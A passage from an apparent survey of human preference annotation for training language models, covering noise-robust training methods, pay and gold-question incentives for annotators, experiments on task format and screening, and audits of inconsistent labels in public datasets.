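Most of the benefit came from the first step, probably because this weighting is mild. Huang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B on MultiPref, a public dataset of 10,461 comparisons by 227 annotators. They measured its length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2, in which an AI judge compares a model's answers with those of an older GPT-4. The method raised the win rate from 35.6% to 38.3%. The rate was 37.5% without the weighting and 35.8% without the reliability estimates. The estimates increased the share of comparisons treated as ties from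 12% to 29%. Removing the comparisons that annotators had marked with low confidence raised the win rate only to 36.1%, so discarding doubtful cases does not fully explain the improvement.

The labels in these experiments came from people, so the noise was real. However, AI models judged the results, and the method didn't always help. On MultiPref, with a stronger starting model, it slightly lowered the score on a harder test in two of three cases. The second dataset, drawn from HelpSteer2, had no annotator identities, so the researchers treated each position in the list of ratings as one person. The method improved most scores there too, but we can't learn much about any individual annotator from a reliability estimate for a list position.

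Even with true identities, the estimates are a poor basis for dismissing annotators. Huang and colleagues found that most of the lowest-scoring annotators on MultiPref had labeled very few comparisons.

RE-PO, the method of Cao and colleagues, can work with only one label per comparison because it checks each label against the model being trained. Suppose an annotator is estimated to be right 80% of the time, and the model gives the annotator's choice a probability of 0.1. The chance that the label is correct is then 0.8 × 0.1 / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9), or 31%, so training mostly favors the response the annotator rejected. On MultiPref, RE-PO raised Llama-3-8B's length-corrected win rate from 36.7% to 41.1%.

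This approach risks being circular. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that a badly misaligned starting model could give high confidence to wrong labels. Any bias the model already has could cause the same problem on a smaller scale. For example, if the model favors long answers, annotators who don't will look unreliable. Cao and colleagues checked their reliability estimates by adding artificial errors to a dataset, and the estimates closely followed the true rates. But adding random errors doesn't test for a bias that the model and the annotators share.

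*When Human Preferences Flip* (Xu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) estimates a separate flip probability for each comparison. Its method, Flipping-Aware DPO, predicts this probability from the length of the responses, how unlikely the text is under the model, and the gap between the model's scores for the two responses. It then substitutes the probability for e in the flip formula and trains on the result. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.1, the training push has a strength of 0.9 without this correction and 0.21 with a flip probability of 0.2. The push is zero at a flip probability of 0.5 and reverses above that. This limits the harm from wrong labels, but it also weakens the effect of correct labels that contradict the model, from which the model could learn the most.

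The main results come from simulated label flips that depended on features of the responses. When Xu and colleagues reversed 40% of the labels in the UltraFeedback dataset, a small model trained in the ordinary way predicted the original labels of test comparisons only 52% of the time. Flipping-Aware DPO reached 71%, and the next best method 54%. Ordinary training did little better than chance even though 60% of the labels were right, which illustrates how much harm errors can do when they depend on the content of the responses. But the researchers generated the flips with the same type of formula that their method uses to detect them, which gave it an advantage it wouldn't have with human mistakes.

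On UltraFeedback's unaltered labels, the method predicted test labels more accurately than ordinary training (73% against 68%), but the resulting model's responses were no better, with a win rate of 66.9% against 67.0%. An AI model produced those labels, so the comparison provides little evidence about human error.

The features are also symmetric between the two responses. They include the average length and the size of the length difference, but not which response is longer. The estimated flip probability can therefore rise for pairs that are long or uneven in length, but it can't represent a habit of choosing the longer response.

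## What theory says about paying for careful work

Dawid–Skene and its successors treat carelessness as a fixed trait that the developer has to estimate and work around, while economists treat it as a choice. Reading two long responses takes the annotator effort, but the developer receives the same kind of label whether or not the annotator read anything.

Paying for careful annotation is a principal–agent problem, in which a principal (the developer) pays an agent (the annotator) for work that depends on effort the principal can't see. Economists call the resulting temptation to slack moral hazard. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), which applies the idea to teams of AI agents, distinguishes it from adverse selection, where the principal can't see what type of agent it is dealing with. A qualification test addresses adverse selection by showing who can judge well, but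 it can't show whether those people will make the effort once the work begins.

Pay can encourage careful work only if it depends on something that effort changes. According to *Teaming Up with AI* (2026), which applies the same theory to work shared with AI, pay should also compensate workers for their effort and for the risk that good work fails through bad luck.

### What each kind of pay rewards

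If a careful comparison takes three minutes and a skimmed one takes one minute, a piece rate of 75 cents per comparison pays a careful annotator $15 an hour and a skimmer $45. An hourly wage of $15 removes the reward for hurrying but doesn't reward care, since an annotator who idles for two minutes and then clicks earns the same as one who reads.

A piece rate also reduces what annotators earn when they work carefully. If more work is always available, an annotator who spends two extra minutes on a careful comparison gives up the $1.50 they could have earned by skimming others. Under an hourly wage, the employer pays for those minutes, so care takes more mental effort but doesn't reduce the annotator's earnings. A bonus for passing checks therefore has to be larger with a piece rate than with an hourly wage.

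The threat of removal works like a bonus. If an annotator values staying on a project at $50 more than their next best job, and failing a check means removal, then passing the check is worth $50 to them. The threat weakens near the end of a project, when there is little future work to lose.

### How large a bonus has to be

Suppose a careful annotator answers each gold question correctly 80% of the time and a guesser 50%. With two questions, both to be answered correctly, they pass 64% and 25% of the time. Care adds 39 percentage points to the chance of earning the bonus. If care costs the annotator $1 over the whole batch, the bonus must be at least 1/0.39, or about $2.56. In general,

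smallest bonus = cost of care / (chance of passing with care − chance of passing by guessing)

| Gold questions | Careful annotator passes | Guesser passes | Smallest bonus | Average bonus paid for careful work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, both correct | 64% | 25% | $2.56 | $1.64 |
| 10, at least 7 correct | 88% | 17% | $1.41 | $1.24 |
| 10, at least 8 correct | 68% | 5% | $1.60 | $1.09 |
| 10, at least 9 correct | 38% | 1% | $2.74 | $1.03 |

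With ten questions and a pass mark of eight, a bonus of about $1.60 is enough. A pass mark of seven needs a slightly smaller bonus, because a careful annotator is still 1.7 times as likely as a guesser to get seven answers right, but less than half as likely to get six. *Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026), which studies paying someone to control a noisy system, derives the same kind of rule. With two levels of effort and two levels of pay, the payer should pay more when the results are sufficiently more likely under high effort than under low effort.

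Higher pass marks reduce the average payout because annotators who guess rarely earn the bonus, but they also make the bonus unreliable for careful annotators, who miss a pass mark of nine 62% of the time. Annotators who depend on the money would probably want higher base pay to offset that risk, which could cancel the saving.

The calculation assumes that annotators can't recognize the gold questions. If they can, they could earn any of these bonuses with a few cents' worth of effort, by taking care on the gold questions and answering everything else carelessly.

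### Measuring attention without an answer key

Gold questions need known answers, which most comparisons lack. In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare two ways of checking annotators that don't require known answers. Like Cai and Li, they assume that an annotator reads a share η of the comparisons carefully and picks at random, with equal probability, on the rest. When reading carefully, the annotator picks each response with probability equal to the share of people who prefer it, so if 70% of people prefer the civil email to the landlord, the annotator picks it with probability 0.7.

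One option is to have an expert label some of the same comparisons. The other is to show the annotator some comparisons twice and see whether the labels match. In both cases

chance of a match = (1 + c × η) / 2

and c measures how much each check reveals about attention. With an expert, c is the average of 4 × (p − 1/2) × (q − 1/2), where p and q are the probabilities that a careful annotator and the expert pick the same given response. It is close to zero when most comparisons are close calls. With repeated comparisons, c depends only on how often careful annotators change their minds.

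The table applies the formula to the task of telling full attention from 80% attention, with a 5% chance of error in each direction.

| Check | Matches at full attention | Matches at 80% attention | Items needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert, comparisons that split people 70–30 | 58% | 56.4% | about 10,300 |
| Expert, comparisons that split people 95–5 | 90.5% | 82.4% | about 190 |
| Repeats, careful annotators change 1% of choices | 99% | 89.2% | about 50 |
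| Repeats, careful annotators change 10% of choices | 90% | 82% | about 200 |

Liu, Wang and colleagues estimate that an expert would need to check 100 to 500 items on three of the four public datasets they examined. This is far below 10,300 because the datasets mix clear and close comparisons, and because the researchers generously assume that the checker knows the true share of people who prefer each response. They still conclude that expert checks are impractical. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, a weekly check would cover a few hundred of them. A company that could afford this might as well hire the experts to do the labeling, though it would then need a way to check the experts.

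Repeats cost less and don't penalize unusual tastes, but they depend heavily on the assumption that inattentive people choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer response without reading either would match on every repeat and appear perfectly attentive. So would someone who recognizes the comparison and remembers their earlier choice. The advantage of repeats in the paper is also calculated from assumed rates of how often careful people change their minds. A developer would have to measure those rates before relying on the method.

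### Fixed bonuses and proportional pay

Liu, Wang and colleagues then ask how pay should depend on the checks. They measure each payment scheme by the gap between the developer's payoff and what it would be if the developer could see effort directly. The gap exists because every check involves some luck, and the developer has to pay an annotator who dislikes risk extra to accept it. An annotator who cared only about average pay would not need the extra, and proportional pay would then close the gap with any number of checks.

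For annotators who dislike risk, a fixed bonus for passing leaves a gap that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of items checked. With pay proportional to the share of checks passed, the gap shrinks in proportion to 1/n, the fastest rate any scheme can achieve. Going from 100 checks to 400 cuts the gap to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to about 44% with a fixed bonus. These rates apply to large numbers of checks, so they don't show which scheme is better with ten.

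The fixed bonus does worse because annotators adjust to it. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, prove this for a wider class of tests. Suppose the pass mark is 80% and an annotator's true accuracy is 88%. With 100 gold questions, the annotator passes about 99% of the time. With 400, the annotator can ease off to about 84% accuracy and still pass about as often. Because more checking lets annotators aim closer to the pass mark, a developer that wants 88% accuracy and checks many items should set the pass mark just below 88%, not at a lower figure it regards as a minimum.

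Liu, Cai and colleagues point out that this response to the pass mark also gives the developer clearer control over how much effort people choose, which proportional pay does not guarantee. That control may matter more to the developer than a faster theoretical rate.

### An experiment with two kinds of gold question

The same paper derives that gold questions should have nearly certain answers and look like the rest of the work. The researchers score ordinary comparisons with an existing reward model and select those on which it is most confident. On most of the six preference datasets they tried, the model's choice matched the recorded label in more than 90% of the tenth of comparisons where it was most confident. Some answers could still be wrong, so they suggest that experts review the selection. Review could also remove questions that reward the model's own biases, such as a preference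 for length.

The researchers tested the method on 90 people recruited through Prolific, a platform for online studies. Each person judged which of two responses was safer in nine tasks, two of which were gold questions. Half the group received gold questions chosen by the reward model. The other half received the same two questions with an added line that identified them as attention checks and told the annotator which response to select. The researchers measured how well people did on the other seven tasks.

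| Gold questions | Accuracy of those who passed | Accuracy of those who failed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the reward model | 92.2% | 81.1% | 11.1 points |
| With a written instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% | 7.0 points |

Both kinds of question separated more accurate people from less accurate ones. The accuracy gap was 4.1 points larger with the disguised questions, but the experiment doesn't establish that they work better. With 45 people per group and seven tasks each, chance alone gives that difference a standard error of at least five points.

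Everyone received the same base payment and could earn the same bonus, worth half that amount. The study had no comparison group with a different bonus or none, so it tests detection but not the effect of the bonus. The seven ordinary tasks had fairly clear answers, so the results provide little evidence about close comparisons.

Gold questions with near-certain answers may also miss partial inattention. Liu, Cai and colleagues describe a second kind of annotator, whose inattention shrinks every score gap in the Bradley–Terry formula. If it halves the gaps, this annotator still has a 99% chance of correctly answering a gold question that 99.99% of careful readers would answer the same way, and a 98% chance of passing two such questions. On an ordinary comparison that careful readers decide 75–25, the annotator's split is only 63–37. Moderately difficult questions would catch more people who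 skim, but the gold answers to such questions are less trustworthy, as in qualification tests.

### Paying for agreement with other annotators

If there is no trustworthy answer, a developer can pay each annotator based on other annotators' choices, an approach called peer prediction. Paying only for agreement works poorly because annotators could all agree by always clicking on the left. Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, avoid this problem by combining three comparisons.

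Suppose the landlord example includes a third email, C, a brief reminder that most people rank below the civil email B but above the insulting email A. Dana compares A with B, Eli compares A with C, and Fay compares B with C. If Dana picks B, Dana earns two units when Eli prefers C to A and Fay prefers B to C, because the three choices then fit the ranking B, C, A from best to worst. Dana loses two units if Eli and Fay both choose the other way, and otherwise earns nothing. If Dana picks A, the gains and losses swap. A developer can add two units to every payment so that nobody ends up owing money.

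If 60% of people prefer C to A and 60% prefer B to C, picking B earns an average of 2 × 0.36 − 2 × 0.16, or 0.4 units. On average, picking A loses 0.4 units and guessing earns nothing. Dana doesn't need to know these percentages. Dana's preference for B is evidence that others also find B strong and A weak, so reporting it honestly has the best expected payoff.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is then stable, meaning that nobody gains by deviating alone. It also pays at least as well as any other stable arrangement in which everyone follows the same strategy. The proof requires that if most people prefer B to C and most prefer C to A, an even larger majority prefers B to A. The Bradley–Terry model has this property.

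A test of the scheme used existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi by 5,000 people. Honest answers would have earned 78.5% of them a positive payment, compared with about half if everyone had answered at random. The average honest payment was only 0.14 units, with each person's payment averaged over 100 sets of comparisons. Chance variation in such an average is also about 0.14 units, so 100 sets are too few to judge one person reliably. Nobody received these payments, so the test can't show whether they would make people more careful.

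### Shortcuts that everyone can take

Peer prediction can reward shortcuts that annotators share. If everyone picks the longer response without reading, their choices always fit a single ranking, by length, so each person earns 0.67 units on average, nearly five times the honest payment in the sushi data. Chen and colleagues' proof doesn't cover this case, because the annotators in their model know nothing about the responses except which one they prefer.

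Copying from a language model is a similar shortcut. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, propose that the developer also collect a language model's answers. Their score rewards an annotator for agreeing with a peer on the same question, and subtracts agreement between the pair's answers to two different questions that the model answered the same way. Someone who only copies the model scores close to zero. In tests with simulated cheating, the method was good at catching annotators who copied or guessed on some questions. It is less reliable against annotators who form their own opinion first and then decide when to replace it. The same approach could in principle correct for length, but only if the developer already suspects that shortcut.

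Paying for correct answers also becomes less effective as AI suggestions become more accurate. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, study annotators who can either check a suggestion or accept it unread. Suppose checking costs an annotator 10 cents and always catches a mistake. If the suggestions are wrong 20% of the time, a reward of 50 cents per correct answer makes checking worthwhile. If they are wrong 1% of the time, the reward has to be $10. Yin and colleagues prove that any payment based only on accuracy, including pay for gold questions, has to grow without limit to keep annotators checking as the suggestions improve.

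They propose planting wrong suggestions and paying a bonus for correcting them. If 5% of tasks contain planted mistakes, a $2 bonus makes the expected reward for checking 10 cents per task, however good the AI is. The planted mistakes have to look natural, and somebody has to know they are mistakes. A developer could plant a false claim about the thirty-day deadline, but not a wrong opinion about whether the email should be angry.

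### When the comparison is a matter of opinion

Suppose a developer uses two comparisons about tone as gold questions and counts the civil response as correct. An annotator who reads both carefully and honestly prefers the angry response never passes, while a guesser passes 25% of the time, so the bonus pays more for guessing than for honest disagreement. The annotator can earn it reliably only by reporting the developer's preference. Because good gold questions look like ordinary ones, the annotator has to do this on every comparison about tone, and a true 70–30 split in preferences may turn into near-unanimous labels.

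Liu, Cai and colleagues exclude controversial questions for a related reason. Their theory requires that more effort makes the "correct" answer more likely, which may not be true of controversial questions. The distortion, like pressure from reviewers, matters most when the developer wants to learn what people think.

Peer-based pay has the same weakness when people know that they are in a minority. If Dana firmly prefers the angry email but knows that most people don't, she loses an average of 0.4 units by reporting honestly and earns an average of 0.4 by misreporting. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption that annotators are similar may fail for polarized subjects such as politics. They suggest that it is reasonable for judging the quality of language models' responses. This is true for factual mistakes, but much less so for tone or contested advice.

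Of these checks, an annotator who disagrees consistently is certain to pass only repeated comparisons, but someone who follows a fixed rule without reading will pass them too. As with qualification tests, a developer could limit gold questions to points that the instructions clearly decide and use repeats for the rest. Annotators may then notice which subjects carry a bonus and save their effort for those. On questions of taste, the developer can pay for signs of attention, such as consistent choices or specific reasons, but not for the right answer.

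## What controlled experiments show about task format and annotator choice

The payment schemes described above depend on assumptions about how annotators behave. Experiments can test such assumptions by changing one part of the annotation process and keeping the rest the same. Researchers have done this for task format, the choice of annotators and the number of labels, but seldom for instructions or pay.

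### Rating one response or choosing between two

Developers usually ask annotators to choose between two responses because they expect this to be more reliable than scoring each one. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, tested this expectation with 33 students on a graduate computing course and 720 pairs of responses from Anthropic's 2022 dataset. In one task, students rated each response on its own from 1 to 5. In the other, the same students saw the same responses in pairs, picked one or neither, and said how much better it was. Two students judged each item. The researchers left "quality" undefined so that students would apply their own views.

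To compare the formats, the researchers turned each pair of ratings into a choice, so that a 4 and a 2 counted as a preference for the first response.

| | Choices derived from ratings | Direct choices |
|---|---|---|
| Both students made the same choice | 54% | 59% |
| Same choice, or at least one had no preference | 86% | 81% |
| Weighted kappa | 0.38 | 0.40 |

Neither format was clearly more reliable, but they often produced different labels. A student's direct choice matched the choice derived from the same student's ratings on only 60% of pairs, with a kappa of 0.50. Dsouza and Kovatchev suggest that the formats may measure different things. They may be right, but no student did the same task twice. If students would have repeated only 65% of their direct choices a few weeks later, ordinary inconsistency would account for most of the mismatches and very little would come from the format.

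The study also found few items that were ambiguous in both formats. Students differed by three points or more on about 10% of ratings and 13% of choices. The overlap between these two sets was 0.25 on a scale where 1 means identical, while unrelated sets of those sizes would score roughly 0.11. The researchers conclude that difficulty depends more on the design of the task than on the item. With only two students per item, though, a large disagreement can come from a single slip that is unlikely to happen again in the other format.

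Eight language models then labeled the same pairs, choosing the response to which they assigned the higher probability. Two models usually agreed with each other more than two students did, with a kappa above 0.8 in four of the five pairings. This high agreement was predictable because three of the pairings matched a model with a further-trained version of itself. Models and people mostly differed on which items were ambiguous, with an overlap below 0.07. None of the models had more than 8 billion parameters, and agreement with people rose with size, so the figures are weak evidence about current models. They do illustrate that models can agree closely with one another without reproducing human labels.

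### Which format trains a better reward model

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2025) compared the formats by training reward models on each. Annotators from Scale AI rated two responses to a prompt, then chose between them on a six-step scale with no option for a tie, and wrote a reason for their choice. Three to five people judged most pairs. Their agreement, measured by weighted kappa, was 0.49 before filtering, slightly above the students' 0.43 for choices that included strength. The researchers filtered and averaged the choices much as they had filtered the ratings for HelpSteer2, and also dropped near-ties, which left 7,118 pairs.

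Researchers trained the same 70-billion-parameter model in several ways and tested each version on RewardBench. To account for how strongly annotators preferred one response over the other, they multiplied the ranking loss by 1 for "slightly better", 2 for "better" and 3 for "much better".

| What the reward model learned from | RewardBench score |
|---|---|
| Helpfulness ratings | 93.0 |
| Choices, ignoring strength | 91.5 |
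| Choices, weighted by strength | 92.7 |
| Ratings first, then choices weighted by strength | 93.7 |

RewardBench has 2,985 comparisons, so each score has a sampling error of about half a point. Ratings and strength-weighted choices therefore performed about equally well. Ignoring preference strength, as most teams do, lowered scores more than switching format did. Written reasons didn't help. Models trained to write a justification before choosing scored at most 88.1, while a similar model trained to give only the choice scored 90.0.

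The advantage of using strength did not carry over to the dialogue model. When Wang and colleagues trained dialogue models directly on the choices, the model that ignored strength scored 52.8 on Arena Hard, a test marked by an AI judge, and the model trained on choices weighted by strength scored 52.9, with a margin of error of nearly three points either way.

Annotators in this study rated the responses just before choosing between them, and probably tried to be consistent. The difference between two responses' ratings correlated at 0.90 with the final preference, compared with 0.55 for the students, who did the two tasks at different times. Averaging and filtering must also have raised the 0.90 correlation. The choices still added some information, because 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness ratings had an overall winner.

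Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, tested a similar question on trained models. They had 1,095 people in the United States and Germany rate responses to prompts about gender, then trained seven language models on versions of the data. They used an AI judge to score the models' toxicity. Training on five-point ratings lowered the toxicity score by 0.242, compared with 0.225 for three-point ratings and 0.198 for two-point ratings.

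The researchers produced the shorter-scale data by merging categories in the five-point answers and, for the two-point version, deleting the neutral ones, so no annotator used the shorter scales. The experiment therefore measures how much is lost by discarding detail after collection. People who are offered only two options might think about the question differently.

The same study compared four ways to handle disagreement between annotators. Keeping every rating lowered toxicity by 0.242, averaging the ratings by 0.229, taking the majority by 0.158, and keeping only unanimous ratings by 0.039. The last result is unsurprising because people disagreed about some 85% of the responses, which left few to train on. Comparing averaging with majority voting is more informative because both leave at most one label per response. Averaging did better, which suggests that the outvoted ratings contained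 useful information. This is a reason to be cautious about discarding outliers, a common practice.

### Reading a response or hearing it

Developers of voice assistants often convert text datasets to speech and keep the original labels. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly, 2026) tested whether labels collected on text still apply to speech. The study took 100 prompts with two responses each from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations, and randomly assigned people to read the responses or hear them in a synthetic voice. The 94 people who passed an attention check each rated the responses to 20 prompts on a slider from 1 to 100, and about nine people rated each response in each format.

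The study gives a rare estimate of how many raters a developer needs. Its measure, the intraclass correlation, is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from the responses and not from differences between raters or from chance. If one person's ratings have a reliability of r, the average of k people's ratings has a reliability of

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

The single-rater figures were 0.24 for text and 0.31 for audio, a difference that could be due to chance. The other figures in the table come from the formula.

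| Raters per response | Text | Audio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.56 | 0.64 |
| 9 | 0.74 | 0.80 |

A reliability coefficient of 0.5 is usually considered moderate, and 0.75 good. Broukhim and colleagues conclude that moderate reliability takes three or four raters and good reliability about nine, whereas most InstructGPT comparisons had one.

These figures may be too optimistic for preference annotation. They describe ratings of all 200 responses, and some of the consistency comes from prompts whose two responses are both good or both bad, which doesn't help anyone choose between them. The number of raters needed also varies with the pair. One person's rating picked the same winner as the whole panel on 76–78% of prompts when an AI model gave the two responses very different ratings, but on only 49–52% when the AI ratings were close. The researchers suggest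 using two raters for pairs that a model finds clearly different and three for the rest.

Readers and listeners preferred the same response on only 53 of the 100 prompts. Listening did not necessarily cause all of this disagreement, because two panels of readers would also disagree on many close pairs, and the main comparison includes no second panel of readers. Better evidence comes from a statistical model of the individual ratings, which fits significantly better when the effect of listening can vary by prompt. Length also helped responses slightly less when people heard them, perhaps because listeners can't skim. The participants were all in the United States and the researchers removed sensitive content, so the results may not extend to contested subjects.

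### Reasons for choices that nobody made

In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), fifty annotators chose between pairs of AI responses and then explained each choice on a second page. On a fifth of the trials, that page showed the response they had rejected and described it as the one they had selected. The annotators failed to notice 91% of these 200 swaps.

One person preferred a response explaining that the "morning star" is the planet Venus. When the page swapped in the other response, which called Lucifer a planet, they praised it as "specific and accurate". People who didn't notice a swap wrote reasons about as long as those given for unswapped choices, and took about as long to write them.

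This is a problem for developers who audit annotators' reasons, because an explanation of the wrong response could pass most of the checks used for PrivacyAlign and still have nothing to do with why the annotator made the original choice. But the result doesn't show that the original choices were bad. Participants could no longer see both responses, and most people would reasonably trust the software to remember what they had clicked. Some of their reasons described the response they had originally chosen, and 40% of participants showed some awareness that something was wrong. Keeping both responses visible while annotators write would make these mistakes easier to notice.

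### Screening annotators before the work

The best experimental evidence on screening is older and concerns document summaries. *A Needle in a Haystack* (Zhang, Mille and colleagues, 2022) began with 200 Mechanical Turk workers who had each completed more than 1,000 tasks with an approval rate of at least 99%. After training, the workers judged three summaries on six yes-or-no criteria. Only 26 (13%) passed the attention check and made no more than one mistake. They could then take on a longer job of ten tasks, which 12 (6% of the original group) finished.

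The researchers then asked the 12 to rate how far two summaries contained the same information. The eight who completed the task reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.534, compared with 0.080 for a separate group of 276 workers who hadn't gone through the screening. Agreement therefore carried over to a new task, though 0.534 is below Krippendorff's minimum for tentative conclusions.

It is less clear that accuracy carried over. On a sample of 50 questions, the screened workers' ratings had a correlation of 0.03 with those of experts. The confidence interval ran from −0.61 to 0.65, so the true relationship could be fairly strong or absent. The experts also agreed only moderately with each other (alpha of 0.52), so their ratings were not a firm standard. The screening missed some careless work too, since one of the 12 successful workers had submitted most of the longer job's tasks faster than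 a person could normally read the articles.

The difference in agreement reflects the whole procedure, including the training, the test and the selection of workers willing to finish a long job. The unscreened workers completed about two tasks each, so they also had less practice. A developer can't tell from the difference which part of the screening was worth paying for. Because the comparison group consisted of new workers, the experiment also doesn't show how the 174 people who failed the test would have done.

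Annotator selection can also change whose views a model learns. Ali and colleagues trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from different groups. Models trained on women's ratings had toxicity scores 0.035 lower than models trained on men's. This difference is slightly smaller than the 0.044 gap between five-point and two-point ratings, and less than half the 0.084 gap between keeping every rating and taking the majority. Agreement within each group was low, with alphas between 0.33 and 0.44, so a person's group was a poor predictor of their ratings.

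### More labels or more accurate ones

A developer with a fixed budget can buy many cheap labels or fewer careful ones. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-based Large Language Model Alignment*, studied the effects of label quantity and accuracy in more than 12,000 experimental runs with simulated annotators. An existing reward model supplied the true scores, and the simulated annotator chose between two responses by the Bradley–Terry formula. The gap between the two scores was multiplied by β, a measure of the annotator's skill. With β at 1, the annotator is right 73% of the time when the gap is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 3. Across the skill levels tested, between 5% and 38% of labels were wrong.

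The researchers trained new reward models on these labels, used each one to pick the best of 500 responses, and scored the picks with the original reward model. Bradley–Terry models did best when fewer than 10% of labels were wrong. At higher error rates, performance fell less with a simpler method, which trains an ordinary classifier to predict whether a response won its comparison from that response alone. This method also improved more steadily as the number of labels rose from 5,000 to 40,000.

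The main comparisons varied accuracy and quantity separately, so they don't show how many extra labels would make up for a given rise in errors. As a rough guide, the theory of random flips implies that reducing the error rate from 30% to 20% is worth (0.6/0.4)², or 2.25, times as many labels. A developer could use that to decide whether more careful annotators are worth their higher price, but only if annotators' errors are random.

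Sun and colleagues also had the simulated annotators compare responses to different prompts. This produced better reward models, especially when the two responses to each prompt were very similar. The original reward model can score any response, so it can easily compare a recipe with a letter to a landlord. The simulation can't show whether people could do this consistently, which remains an open question.

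The simulated annotators were at least as accurate as a coin toss on every pair, so on average their errors didn't reverse the order of two responses. Wu tested more severe errors by reversing labels in Anthropic's dataset. For a small reward model, reversing about 16% of labels at random halved the average gap between the scores of chosen and rejected responses. For a larger model, halving the gap took about 33%. The flip formula gives a similar result for clear preferences: reversing 16% of labels shrinks the gap for a 90% preference from 2.20 to about 1.2.

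Reversing 10% of labels lowered accuracy by only 0.9 points, so a developer who tracked accuracy alone would probably miss the damage. Reversing the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps nearly destroyed the signal, while reversing the 30% with the largest gaps left it largely intact. This difference is hard to explain from the theory, which predicts that consistent errors do harm wherever they occur. If the result holds for human mistakes, developers should spend more of their checking time on close comparisons, where reviewers' own judgments are least reliable.

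### Experiments that are still missing

None of these studies randomly assigns annotators to different instructions, reviewers or rates of pay and then compares the dialogue models trained on their labels. The experiment with disguised gold questions did not vary the bonus. Liu and colleagues varied annotators' guidance and tools, but did not measure the effect beyond the reward model.

*Instruction Quality Matters* (2026) is about improving the prompts that models answer, not the guidelines that annotators follow. Its labels came from reward models and matched the majority of human judges in 71.4% of the cases checked.

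The closest experiment on training annotators is *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, 2025), in which people compared short clips from a driving game. The car loses a point for each move and gains points for coins and for reaching its goal. People can prefer the clip in which the car scores more points or the one in which it makes better decisions, and a learning algorithm has to assume one or the other. Training people in either standard brought their choices close to it. Changing only the wording of the question had a weaker effect, which was significant only in some settings. When people had to apply their training to a new game, those trained in one of the standards no longer followed it, possibly because they were tired.

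The game shows that instructions can change labels even when the underlying goals stay fixed. In a similar experiment for dialogue, the developer would give two randomly chosen groups of annotators the same prompts and responses but different instructions, then train a dialogue model on each group's labels. Other people would compare the two models' answers without knowing which model wrote each one. To test the effect of pay or reviewing, the developer would keep the instructions the same and change the bonus or the reviewer.

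Distinguishing a 53% win rate from an even split would take about 2,200 comparisons, or 110 hours at three minutes each. The developer would also need several groups of annotators for each set of instructions, because with only one group, the quirks of a few prolific annotators could be mistaken for an effect of the instructions. Using three groups for each of the two sets of instructions would require collecting six sets of labels and training six dialogue models.

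## What audits of finished datasets found

Auditors of a released dataset can use different standards for calling a label wrong. They might check whether the same annotator gives the same label later, whether a second annotator agrees, whether similar pairs have consistent labels, or whether the chosen response is acceptable at all. A label can pass one of these tests and fail the others, so two audits of the same data can report very different error rates and both be correct.

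### Whether people give the same answer twice

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that many annotators' answers may not express any preference. They draw on survey research going back to the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question twice, months apart, often gave almost unrelated answers.

One proposed scale ranks annotators' answers by how much they reveal about their preferences. Non-attitudes rank lowest, because people give them only when the task demands an answer. Constructed preferences rank higher. People form these on the spot from whatever stands out, so a new wording can change them. Stable preferences rank highest, because they stay the same over time and when the question is reworded. A separate category, measurement artifacts, covers failures of the task, such as an annotator misreading what to rate. The proposed remedies are to discard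 or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where preferences are constructed, repair tasks that produce artifacts, and train on stable preferences.

Researchers looked for inconsistent ratings in two public datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbots' responses from 1 to 100. In PluriHarms, 100 people rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100. The researchers called a pair of similar items inconsistent when one person's ratings of them differed by at least 15 points. By this measure, 136 of 683 pairs in PRISM (19.9%) and 240 of 673 in PluriHarms (35.7%) were inconsistent. But 392 of the 673 PluriHarms pairs involved prompts that the researchers considered unequal in harm, so a 15-point gap between their ratings could be justified.

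The paper also reports that the typical PRISM annotator was inconsistent on 56.4% of pairs, which is hard to reconcile with the overall rate of 19.9%. The higher figure seems to come from a much larger pool of pairs, since a robustness check at the same similarity threshold included 43,933. That pool probably includes different responses to the same prompt, which annotators have good reason to score differently.

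The researchers then examined 44 cases in which a PRISM annotator gave clearly different scores to the same response from the same model to the same prompt. One person scored the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a real but unsettled view. These proportions apply only to people who had already been inconsistent, and the categories depend on how the researchers judged whether anyone could plausibly hold a preference about the content. The scores might also have differed because PRISM shows several models' responses to an opening prompt side by side. A plain greeting might get 100 next to an error message and 50 next to a warmer greeting.

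Three pairs of PluriHarms prompts made the same request in different words, and 16.7% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The average ratings for that pair were 79.6 and 64.7, so annotators may have seen a real difference between the two wordings. A pair about finding weaknesses in software is better evidence of unstable ratings, because its averages were almost equal (48.2 and 49.3) but 22.2% of annotators rated the two versions more than 30 points apart.

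### What filtering inconsistent annotators removes

To compare annotators, Ghafouri and colleagues had three language models sort the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as self-harm and privacy, and kept only the assignments on which all three agreed. For each theme in which an annotator had rated at least five prompts, they calculated

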